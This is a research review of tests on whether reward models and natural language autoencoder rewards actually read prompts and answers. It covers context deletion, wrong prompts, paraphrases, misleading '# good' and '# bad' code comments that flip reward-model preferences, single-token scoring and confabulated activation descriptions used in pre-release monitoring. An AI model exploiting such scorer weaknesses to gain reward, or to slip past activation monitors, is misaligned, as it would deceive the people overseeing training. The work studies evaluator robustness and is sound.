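In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model's internals as well as its scores. They trained the model on the HH-RLHF preference data, where the context is the conversation up to the reply. Accuracy fell surprisingly slowly as they deleted more of the context, starting from the beginning.

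| Context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| First 50% | 71.9% |
| First 90% | 68.5% |
| First 97% | 61.8% |

Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model relies mostly on the reply. But the deletions always kept the end of the context, where their own analysis most often found the information needed to judge a reply. In many conversations, the last tenth probably includes the user's latest request. The drop of almost seven points between 90% and 97% fits this, because deleting more than 90% would begin to remove that request.

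Their second piece of evidence concerns *attention*, the weights with which a transformer network combines information from earlier tokens. Depending on the layer, 60% to 89% of the attention went to two special markers, one at the start of the context and one at its end. Dou and colleagues emphasize how little went to the context, which received 5% to 22%. But the reply received only 6% to 20%, and in most layers no more than the context. The marker at the end of the context also comes after all the words of the conversation, so the network can store information about them there, and attention to that marker may be an indirect way of using the context.

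They also report that the model attended more to the context in cases it judged correctly, but the values they plot don't establish this. In both the correct and the incorrect cases, the values for the ten parts of the context add up to about 1, so they show how attention was spread over the context, not how much attention the context received.

The most direct evidence comes from a few hand-edited cases. The edits changed the context so that a good reply no longer suited it, but the reward model still gave the reply a high score. In the illustrated case, the score was 2.87 before the change and 2.95 after it. This is the right kind of test for whether the score depends on how well the reply fits the context, but it would need many more examples, ideally chosen without looking at the scores.

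Their remedy, AttnRM, rewards the network during training for attending to the right parts of the context. A language model first marks the parts that matter for judging the reply. With the settings they used, the training loss for a pair with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} - \big(Z_1 + Z_2\big) + 2.5\,\big(J_1 + J_2\big).$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. Z is the average strength of attention to the marked parts for each answer, before the network converts it into weights. J measures how unevenly that attention is spread, and penalizing it stops the network from raising Z by attending to only a few tokens.

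On four preference tests unlike the training data, AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.7%. Dou and colleagues also trained policies against AttnRM and against an ordinary reward model. The AttnRM policy's summaries won 62% of comparisons and lost 29%, while its answers to requests for help won 38% and lost 22%. A larger gain on summaries makes sense, because nobody can judge a summary without the original text. But higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that a score depends more on the context. A more direct test could give both reward models the same replies with exchanged contexts and compare how much their scores fall.

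### Wrong prompts, generic prompts and paraphrases

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did replace prompts on a large scale, in the ways described earlier. Their main test covers six reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. The answers come from the validation set of HelpSteer2, which has 519 prompts with two human-rated answers each.

The wrong-prompt penalty is the average drop in score when an answer is scored with a wrong prompt instead of its own, measured in standard deviations of the model's scores under the original prompts. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an average answer that loses three standard deviations falls below nearly all answers scored with their original prompts.

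| Reward model | Random wrong prompt | Own prompt beats four random ones | Related prompt | Own prompt beats three related ones | Paraphrase (average change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 | 97% | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 | 97% | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 | 96% | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 | 94% | 0.17 |
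| URM, 8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 | 96% | 0.20 |
| DPA, 7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 | 96% | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 2.77 | 99% | 1.75 | 94% | 0.19 |

Guessing would give only 20% to 25%, so all of these models' scores depend on the prompt. Rewording a prompt without changing the request moved the scores by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so unfamiliar wording alone doesn't explain the penalties. The prompts' constants don't explain them either. When the fixed polite reply from the earlier check replaced every answer, the original prompt beat the random ones only 19% to 21% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

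For ArmoRM and DPA, the random-prompt penalty fell by about half when the wrong prompt was on a similar subject, so much of it was probably a penalty for the wrong topic. Tulu's penalty was about 1.1 in both cases. That value is low partly because of the unit, since Tulu's scores already varied widely from prompt to prompt, but its 88% success rate against random prompts was also the lowest of the seven models.

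On a smaller set of prompts, the researchers tried subtler changes. When the wrong prompt was a sub-question of the original, the penalty for the six larger models fell to between 0.70 and 1.29, and the response scored higher with the original prompt only 69% to 79% of the time. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable. A full explanation of how vaccines work also covers what an antibody does, and it need not score much lower for including more than the user asked for.

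Penalties did not consistently increase with model size. The researchers used 378 prompts, with four answers each, from an earlier dataset called HelpSteer. On these, reward models with 27, 70 and 72 billion parameters had penalties of 3.62, 1.99 and 3.79, respectively. Three ordinary language models acting as judges had penalties between 2.06 and 2.92.

#### What the score is worth without the question

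Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also scored the HelpSteer answers with every prompt replaced by the same generic instruction. This resembles Xu and colleagues' test with no question, but uses conversational answers instead of mathematics. The table shows how many standard deviations higher a model scored an answer that people had rated one standard deviation more helpful than other answers to the same prompt.

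| Reward model | Own prompt | Generic instruction | Random wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM, 8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA, 7B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

When the question was missing, scores from the two Skywork models and URM no longer correlated positively with human judgments. For the other three models, the correlation fell to between about a third and a half of its original value. The negative correlations may arise because a helpful answer follows its own prompt closely and so looks more out of place under another one. On HelpSteer2 the correlation also weakened but stayed positive for all six models, so the size of the effect depends on the data.

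The constant that each prompt adds to its scores, which the tests described so far treat as a nuisance, carries some information about how good the prompt's answers are. The study mainly tested how well reward models choose the best answers from a pool that covers many prompts. The researchers selected the highest-scoring 30% of the HelpSteer answers twice, once by raw score and once after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of answers. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking within a prompt, yet it lowered the average helpfulness of the chosen answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale of 0 to 4. Most of the information in the prompt averages depended on the model seeing the right prompt. Across prompts, average scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 when the model saw the right prompt, but at only −0.03 to 0.15 when it saw the generic instruction.

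The opposite test keeps the prompt and replaces the answer with a generic one. Language-model graders have sometimes given high scores to content-free answers, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer addresses the question.

#### A missing marker can imitate indifference

The table below gives each model's penalty for a random wrong prompt with and without the end-of-text marker mentioned earlier.

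| Reward model | With end marker | Without end marker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.60 | 2.22 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 3.64 | 0.68 |
| URM, 8B | 3.25 | 0.28 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 2.77 | 0.10 |

DPA, which uses a different text format, was unaffected. Leaving out the marker at the start of the text hardly mattered for any model.

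A reward model computes its score from the last token it receives. In training, that token is normally the end marker, so the network learns to evaluate the whole text at that position. Without the marker, the score comes from the answer's last token, which may be a full stop. Someone who tested the smallest Skywork model without the marker would find a penalty of 0.10 and conclude that the question had almost no effect on the score. Any report that a reward model's score does not depend on the prompt should therefore state exactly what text the model received.

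### Why the studies seem to disagree

The findings conflict partly because the tests measure different things. Dou and colleagues measured how often the reward model ranked two replies correctly, and Xu and colleagues' selection test also depends on ranking. The wrong-prompt penalty measures how far the score of one answer falls. Suppose two answers score 3 and 2 under their own question, and −1 and −2 without it. Each has lost four points, but the better answer still scores higher, so accuracy hasn't changed. Answers to the same question usually fit it about equally well, so a model can be very sensitive to that fit and seldom need it to rank them.

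Which measure matters depends on how the reward model is used. Ranking is enough for choosing among several competent answers. In reinforcement learning, a large wrong-prompt penalty is valuable because the policy may drift towards answers that no longer address the prompt.

The effect of removing the question also depends on the task. A mathematical solution can contain an error visible without the question, and it often repeats the quantities given in the question. By contrast, a reply such as "Yes, you can freeze it for three months" has no visible error, and its usefulness depends entirely on what the user asked about. This would explain why the Llama reward models kept most of their value without the question, while several models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test lost theirs.

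Dou and colleagues' result makes sense if the last tenth of the context usually contains the request. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski similarly cut 163 longer conversations down to the user's last message. Across seventeen models, this changed the final answer's score by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, several times as much as a paraphrase did. The earlier conversation clearly affected the score, but this figure doesn't measure how often the ranking of two answers changed.

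Shen and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the newer ones. Their instruction consistency measures nearly the same thing as the test with related prompts, but their result was 49.4% against one wrong question, while the newer test gave 94% to 97% against three. One possible reason is that Shen and colleagues' questions were more alike. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used the four most similar prompts in their dataset, and the original prompt still won 88% to 98% of the time. However, their 519 prompts were varied, so even the most similar ones may not have been very close to the original.

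The other possible reason is that the reward models have improved. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models with the Bradley–Terry loss on only 6,667 pairs. The original prompt beat four random ones 91% of the time for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 95% for the 1.7-billion one. A model trained with this ranking loss can evidently recognize a random wrong prompt, at least when training starts from a recent language model and adjusts all its weights. Running Contrast Instructions on these newer models and measuring D would show how much of the difference is due to the similarity of the questions.

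The form of the training labels also had a large effect. The researchers trained one version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict people's ratings and another to predict only whether an answer was the preferred or the rejected one of its pair. The wrong-prompt penalty was 2.51 for the first version and 0.71 for the second. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs differed much less, at 69% and 65%, so comparing accuracy alone would have given little warning that the second version depended far less on the question.

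Even a penalty of three standard deviations doesn't show that a reward model understands the relation between question and answer. Nearly all the wrong prompts used different words from the right one, so a scorer that counted the words shared by prompt and answer would also have penalized many of them. The related prompts are a harder test, but they can also differ in important words. Pairs of prompts with the same words in a different order would remove this cue, such as "Translate this from German into English" and "Translate this from English into German". No answer in one language can satisfy both.

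## Reward models tested with reworded answers and single words

Paraphrasing an answer changes its words but, unlike shuffling them, keeps its meaning. "Patients who took the medicine recovered sooner" should therefore get about the same score as "The drug outperformed the placebo". If a reward model scores the first sentence much lower, it is responding to the wording.

### reWordBench

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by altering the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways, which they sort into three classes. *Controlled* changes follow a fixed template, such as putting quotation marks around the text. *Naturalistic* changes imitate noise in real use, including paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors. *Domain-targeted* changes apply only to code, mathematics or safety questions.

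Some of these changes could justify a lower score, since an answer inside ten pairs of quotation marks looks odd. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly check the ranking. The better answer should still score higher if both answers get the quotation marks. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred answer is "Dolphin and shark", while the rejected one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one too many. The paraphrased prompt asks for two species that inhabit the sea, and the longer answer still lists three, so the ranking should stay the same.

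The eleven models tested were seven conventional reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, three language models trained to compare two answers, and GPT-4o. The table shows their average accuracy for some of the changes. Guessing would give 50%.

| Class | Change | Before | After | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Quotation marks around prompt and answers | 88% | 88% | 74–95% |
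| Controlled | Preferred answer quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 88% | 72% | 44–87% |
| Naturalistic | Prompt and answers paraphrased | 87% | 75% | 65–82% |
| Naturalistic | One letter replaced in 30% of words | 87% | 81% | 64–89% |
| Naturalistic | Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 87% | 59% | 51–76% |
| Targeted | Answer formats exchanged in mathematics | 88% | 77% | 53–95% |
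| Targeted | "# bad" after every line of both programs | 92% | 90% | 60–99% |
| Targeted | "# bad" after every line of the right program, "# good" after every line of the wrong one | 92% | 35% | 10–69% |

In the paper's opening example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, then one of the top models on RewardBench, reverses its preference when a few words change but the meaning stays the same. Paraphrasing lowered this model's accuracy from 83.0% to 68.5%, so it must have gone from right to wrong on at least 14.5% of the pairs, and on more if it also went from wrong to right on some.

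A small change in score can reverse the ranking of two answers. If they score 2.0 and 1.8, a paraphrase that lowers the first score by 0.3 points is enough. This may be why Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who reworded only the prompts, found changes of less than a quarter of a standard deviation, while Wu and colleagues found many reversals.

An increase in accuracy can also show that a reward model is unstable. Another model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, ranked 69.5% of the program pairs correctly in their original form and 91.5% with "# bad" on every line of both programs. The comments don't change what a program does, so a stable model's accuracy would have stayed the same.

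The last row of the table is the closest to a test for keywords. When the comments called the wrong program good, eight of the eleven models preferred it more often than the right one. A human reviewer might also be suspicious of a program with "bad" on every line, but could check the code.

The results don't all suggest that reward models rely on keywords, though. When the prompt quoted the preferred answer and included an instruction to ignore the quoted text, all eleven models became less accurate. A model that rewarded only word overlap with the prompt would have become more accurate, because every word of the preferred answer was in the prompt. The models may have scored that answer lower because repeating the quoted text looked like disobeying the instruction.

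Some of the drops may not be due to flaws in the reward models. A person can't see that a letter has been replaced with a lookalike, but the replacement gives the network entirely different tokens. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. If a paraphrase corrected the flaw in the rejected answer, for example, the original ranking would no longer be right.

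### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

To make reward models more stable, Wu and colleagues trained one on answers and their paraphrases together. Their data, HelpSteer2, include human ratings of each answer, so the model could learn to predict a rating s directly, without Bradley–Terry comparisons. A language model wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each answer y, and the loss became

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2 .$$

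The first term penalizes errors in predicting the rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the two scores. They set α, the weight on the second term, to 10. If an answer with a rating of 3 scores 3.2 and its paraphrase scores 2.7, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5, so reducing the loss depends almost entirely on bringing the two scores together.

| RewardBench section | Original pairs, standard training | Original pairs, consistency training | Altered pairs, standard training | Altered pairs, consistency training |
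|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The gap between original and altered pairs shrank by about half in the two chat sections and by about a quarter in reasoning. Most of the alterations were not paraphrases, so the training helped even with kinds of changes that it did not include. Just adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings helped less.

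The new model was less accurate on the original pairs in every section. Wu and colleagues argue that the original accuracy is partly due to overfitting, which would make accuracy on the altered pairs the better measure. On safety, however, the new model was less accurate on the altered pairs too. The second term of the loss is zero for a model that gives every answer the same score, so only the first term prevents this trivial solution.

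Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. Language models acting as judges preferred the consistency-trained model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. The advantage was smaller when the two answers differed in length by at most three tokens. Across three setups, its choices won 52% to 58% of these comparisons according to one judge and 47% to 54% according to the other. With only 100 to 250 comparisons per setup, the second judge's results are not clear evidence of an improvement.

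### Every word as an answer

Scoring each word alone shows more directly which words a reward model favors. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3.

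Two models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, gave quite different results. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "love", and its lowest to slurs and words for rape and murder. It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Both models also gave extremely low scores to some words for minority groups. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" −11.31, close to its lowest score for any token. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers in training data.

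Capitalization alone could change a word's score. The Llama-based model scored "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations of its scores across the vocabulary. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect of frequency was significant in five of the ten models.

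They then asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Positive words tended to score higher for "best" and negative words for "worst", so the scores depended on the question. In nine models, the scores for "best" also distinguished more sharply between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. For "worst", only five models distinguished more sharply between the negative words. A few answers, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both questions.

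The reversal between "best" and "worst" is a basic sign that a scorer responds to meaning, but a scorer could also produce it by matching negative answers to negative words in the prompt. A prompt asking for the opposite of the worst thing ever would test this, because it contains "worst" but calls for a positive answer.

One-word answers show which words a reward model scores highly on their own. This can reveal prejudices that ordinary benchmarks miss, and every possible answer can be tested, which is impossible for longer answers. But a one-word answer has no word order, so the test can't show whether the model would distinguish the two drug sentences. A word's score alone also doesn't determine its effect in a sentence. A good answer about criminal law may need the word "murder", even though it is a terrible answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Most of the tokens are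 also unlike any answers the reward models were trained on, so small differences between the scores of code fragments probably mean little. A low score for the name of a group is a reason to test full answers that differ only in which group they mention.

### Which biases a simple correction removes

Fein and colleagues tried to remove known biases from finished reward models without retraining them. Their method, *mechanistic reward shaping*, works on the internal state h, the list of numbers from which the model's final layer computes the score. For length, they averaged the internal states for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents wordiness. They then replaced h with

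$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

which removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest unchanged.

The method worked well against length bias. In an older model that favored long answers, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When five reward models each picked the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the penalty for answers that express uncertainty, and in three of the five models it reduced the preference for options in certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points from 70.1%.

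The correction can also remove useful information. In a separate test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct and incorrect answers, then measured the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where half-strength correction did no harm.

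Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. This makes sense if the direction represents only whether an answer matches the user's suggestion, not whether the suggestion is correct.

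They also class sensitivity to *model style* as too complex for a linear correction. They measured how scores correlate with how typical a text is of one language model rather than others. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but every reward model had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

Finding a direction like p requires knowing which bias to look for. *DynaCF* (2026) similarly criticizes many other remedies for relying on a list of shortcuts chosen in advance.

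### Memorized shortcuts

One way to look for less obvious shortcuts is to examine what a reward model memorizes. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) compares how well reward models predict a person's choice between two answers when that pair was in the training data and when it wasn't. The difference in the average probability assigned to the person's choice is called *counterfactual memorization*. If the average is 0.9 with the pair in the training data and 0.3 without it, counterfactual memorization is 0.6.

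They used two sets of human preferences. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with answers from 21 language models, and their English selection from Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, all with answers from a single model. For each dataset, they trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on 25 subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, and a user's pairs were always in the same subsets.

They then labeled every answer for 84 features, including length, politeness and refusal, and added the information that came with the datasets. A small neural network used all this to predict the reward models' performance. The table shows the share of the variation in performance that the network explained (R²).

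| What the network predicted | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on pairs in the training data | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Performance on pairs not in the training data | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorization | 0.39 | 0.33 |

In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of memorization was which language model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given this information, but they could infer it from the text. They learned to favor answers from the language models people tended to prefer, and memorized the exceptions. When a person preferred the answer from a usually less popular model, the reward models did somewhat worse if the pair was in their training data and much worse if it wasn't. Vocabulary alone may be enough to identify which model wrote an answer, as in the EmoPrefer data.

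Similarly, the reward models generalized well to pairs in which people preferred the longer or more complex answer, but had to memorize pairs in which people preferred the shorter one.

In Community Alignment, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized this trait. That's possible, but these users' choices may also have been harder to predict, leading the models to memorize them one by one.

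How clearly a person preferred one answer also strongly predicted memorization. The reward models memorized clear preferences more than close ones, which Verhoeven and colleagues consider a waste of capacity. In PRISM, the training objective partly explains this pattern because it took the strength of each preference into account. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective didn't account for preference strength.

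All these results are associations, and the setup probably exaggerates memorization. The reward models performed best on held-out data after one pass through the training data, but the researchers trained them for three passes. A smaller version of the experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results, though much larger models may behave differently.

A random split puts answers from the same 21 models in both the training and the test data, so a shortcut based on which model wrote an answer works in both. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out all the answers from certain models, or all the pairs from certain groups of users.

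### Why a scorer has to pass both tests

Wu and colleagues describe their benchmark as the complement of tests that change a text's meaning, such as Shen and colleagues'. A scorer can pass either kind of test without reading the text. The table shows how five scorers would treat two variants of "The drug outperformed the placebo" compared with the original sentence.

| What the score depends on | "Patients who took the medicine recovered sooner" | "The placebo outperformed the drug" |
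|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since all answers score the same | Same score | Same score |
| Topic | Same score | Same score |
| Specific words | Lower score | Same score |
| Exact wording, including word order | Lower score | Lower score |
| Whether the statement matches the report | Same score | Lower score |

The first two scorers pass the paraphrase test because they ignore the statement. The fourth passes the role-swap test only because it lowers the score for any departure from the familiar sentence. Of the essay scorers' two faults, overstability is a failure of the role-swap test and oversensitivity is a failure of the paraphrase test.

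In practice, no reward model gives a paraphrase exactly the same score as the original, so the tester has to compare the effect of swapping the roles with the effect of paraphrasing. If swapping the roles lowers the score by 0.4 points on average but a paraphrase changes it by 0.5, the drop is weak evidence that the model reads the text, because a rewording that keeps the meaning has a larger effect.

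A stricter test compares the two variants directly. With the original report, "Patients who took the medicine recovered sooner" should score higher than "The placebo outperformed the drug", and with the reversed report it should score lower. None of the first four scorers in the table could rank the sentences correctly in both cases.

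## A reward for explaining a model's activations, tested with edited explanations

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Activations can contain information that never appears in the model's answers, such as whether a request looks like a test. A *natural language autoencoder*, a method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, is meant to put this information into English. The method gives a description of an activation a high score if a network can rebuild the activation from the description.

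### How the reward works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and turns it into a list of numbers as long as the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the reconstruction, the verbalizer's reward is the negative squared error,

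$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2 .$$

In practice they apply a logarithm to the error, which leaves the ranking of descriptions unchanged. They also scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. Before the logarithm, a perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one at right angles to the activation scores −2.

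At each step of reinforcement learning, the verbalizer (the policy) writes several descriptions of the same activation and learns from their scores. The reconstructor, which does the scoring, is trained at the same time by regression to rebuild the activations more accurately from these descriptions. Unlike the reward models in the earlier sections, which learned from people's judgments, the reconstructor learns from the texts it scores, without human ratings.

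The formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial style.

They report results as the *fraction of variance explained*,

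$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models started at about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and finished between 0.6 and 0.8.

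In this method, the activation takes the place of the prompt and the description takes the place of the answer. A scorer that reads should give a lower score to a description that is wrong about the activation. This matters because the descriptions contain many false statements, known as *confabulations*. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the claims of four publicly released verbalizers with the source texts. The model labeled 76% to 93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted. Some claims may be about the verbalized model's own processing, which the source text can't confirm, but many are invented names and quotations.

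Anthropic uses the method to check new models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for recurring themes and not to trust single details. The controls from the earlier sections can show whether the reward supports relying on more than recurring themes.

### Descriptions of other activations

The coarsest control is a description of a different activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï took an activation near the end and compared the score of its own description with those of eight descriptions from other conversations. The activation's own description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. A harder test used each description to identify its activation among all 40, which succeeded 95% of the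 time, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing.

Denamganaï also cites a similar result from Chalnev, who developed nearly the same method independently. Chalnev's descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

The score evidently depends on whether the description belongs to the activation. But the 40 conversations came from a general collection of chats, so most competing descriptions were probably about other subjects. A scorer that responded only to the topic could have gotten nearly all the comparisons right. Using pairs of conversations on the same subject would be a stricter test.

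### Missing, reordered and reworded text

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, edited the descriptions themselves, again using a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B. The study's score is a rescaled cosine, with 0 for descriptions matched with the wrong activations and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Unedited descriptions scored 0.84.

| Edit to the description | Share of the score kept |
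|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 89% |
| Function words masked | 85% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

Masking the content words leaves nearly generic text, with the usual length and grammar but no subject. This text earned almost no reward, so the reward doesn't depend only on a familiar format. Familiarity does seem to matter, though. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the source text instead of a description, the score was only 0.27, even though the source text is necessarily accurate. Dingeto attributes most of the gap to extra information in the description and the rest to the reconstructor's training on text like the descriptions.

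Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tried milder edits to look for hidden codes. They shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, and each edit caused only a small drop in the fraction of variance explained. However, shuffling the bullet points kept the words within each point in order, and the points are largely independent observations, so their order should hardly matter to any reader. Condensing a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the fraction substantially, but these edits also remove information.

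Shuffling the words had a much larger effect. In Dingeto's test, the reconstructor lost 63% of its score, whereas a scorer that ignored word order would have lost nothing. Denamganaï also found that order matters. That test measured how far an edit moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of the angle between it and the reconstruction of another conversation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15%, while a typical paraphrase by an outside model moved it by only 2%.

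The two studies measure damage differently, but shuffling did about six times as much damage as paraphrasing in Dingeto's test and seven times as much in Denamganaï's. The absolute size of the effect differs more between the studies. Moving a reconstruction 15% of the way to a wrong one shouldn't remove most of its score. Dingeto used web pages and Denamganaï used the ends of chats, which may explain part of the difference.

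Denamganaï suggests that the verbalizer and reconstructor share a private convention about word order, but the result could also be explained by the role word order plays in ordinary English. It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from lost meaning, because the reconstructor, like BERT in the earlier tests, may handle disordered text badly. A tester could check this with Whitammer and colleagues' method of restoring a fluent order. Swapping the roles in a description would be a better test, because it can make the description false while keeping it fluent and using the right words. For example, if the source says that a bank sued a supplier, the edited description could be "a dispute in which the supplier sued the bank".

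### Names and themes

The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* compares the effects of details and themes. Its author trained an autoencoder for Qwen 3.6-27B and rewrote 400 descriptions in two ways. One version replaced names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind, and the other kept these details but changed the topic and style.

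| Autoencoder | FVE before editing | Loss with details replaced | Loss with themes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's, for Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.413 | 0.219 | 0.072 |
| Anthropic's public checkpoints | 0.712 | 0.394 | 0.103 |

Replacing the details removed a little over half of the variance explained in both cases, about three to four times as much as replacing the themes did. Surprisingly, a language model judged about 90% of the original details to be false. The reconstructor apparently depended on names that never occurred in the source.

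A false name can still be useful evidence. If the verbalizer tends to mention a certain king whenever the text is about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to associate his name with such texts. The score then doesn't depend on whether this particular text mentions him.

Changing a name can also change the theme, so the edits don't cleanly separate details from themes. In the post's main example, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" became "Austin". The first change also shifts the topic from maps to payments. The two versions may also differ in how many words were changed. A cleaner test would replace one map service with another and change the same number of words in both versions.

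Dingeto concludes that a description's score depends on its general sense, while the forum post concludes that it depends on specific names. Their findings are easier to reconcile, because Dingeto's paraphrases presumably kept most of the names, and masking all the content words removed names and themes together. The forum author replaced all the details at once. Neither result shows how much a single wrong detail lowers the score.

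### One false claim

Denamganaï tested this by having a language model alter one claim in a description and leave almost everything else unchanged. For example, it changed a description of a user asking about trademark compliance to one of a user asking about copyright. A judge model discarded the versions whose meaning hadn't really changed, which left 35 conversations.

The original won 60.2% of these comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Altering two or four claims gave similar results, between 56% and 64%. When Denamganaï replaced a word mechanically, without trying to make a particular claim false, the original won 48% to 51% of the time. The reconstructor may therefore slightly favor the original claim, but the evidence is weak.

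The same scorer was right in all 320 comparisons in one test and did little better than chance in the other. The first test measures what Denamganaï calls *identification*, and the second measures *discrimination*. Suppose only one of 40 reports is about a drug trial. The sentence "The placebo outperformed the drug" is enough to identify that report, even if the trial found the opposite. The error matters only when the choice is between that sentence and "The drug outperformed the placebo". In Denamganaï's test, descriptions with a false claim identified their own activation among the 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, about as often as the original descriptions did.

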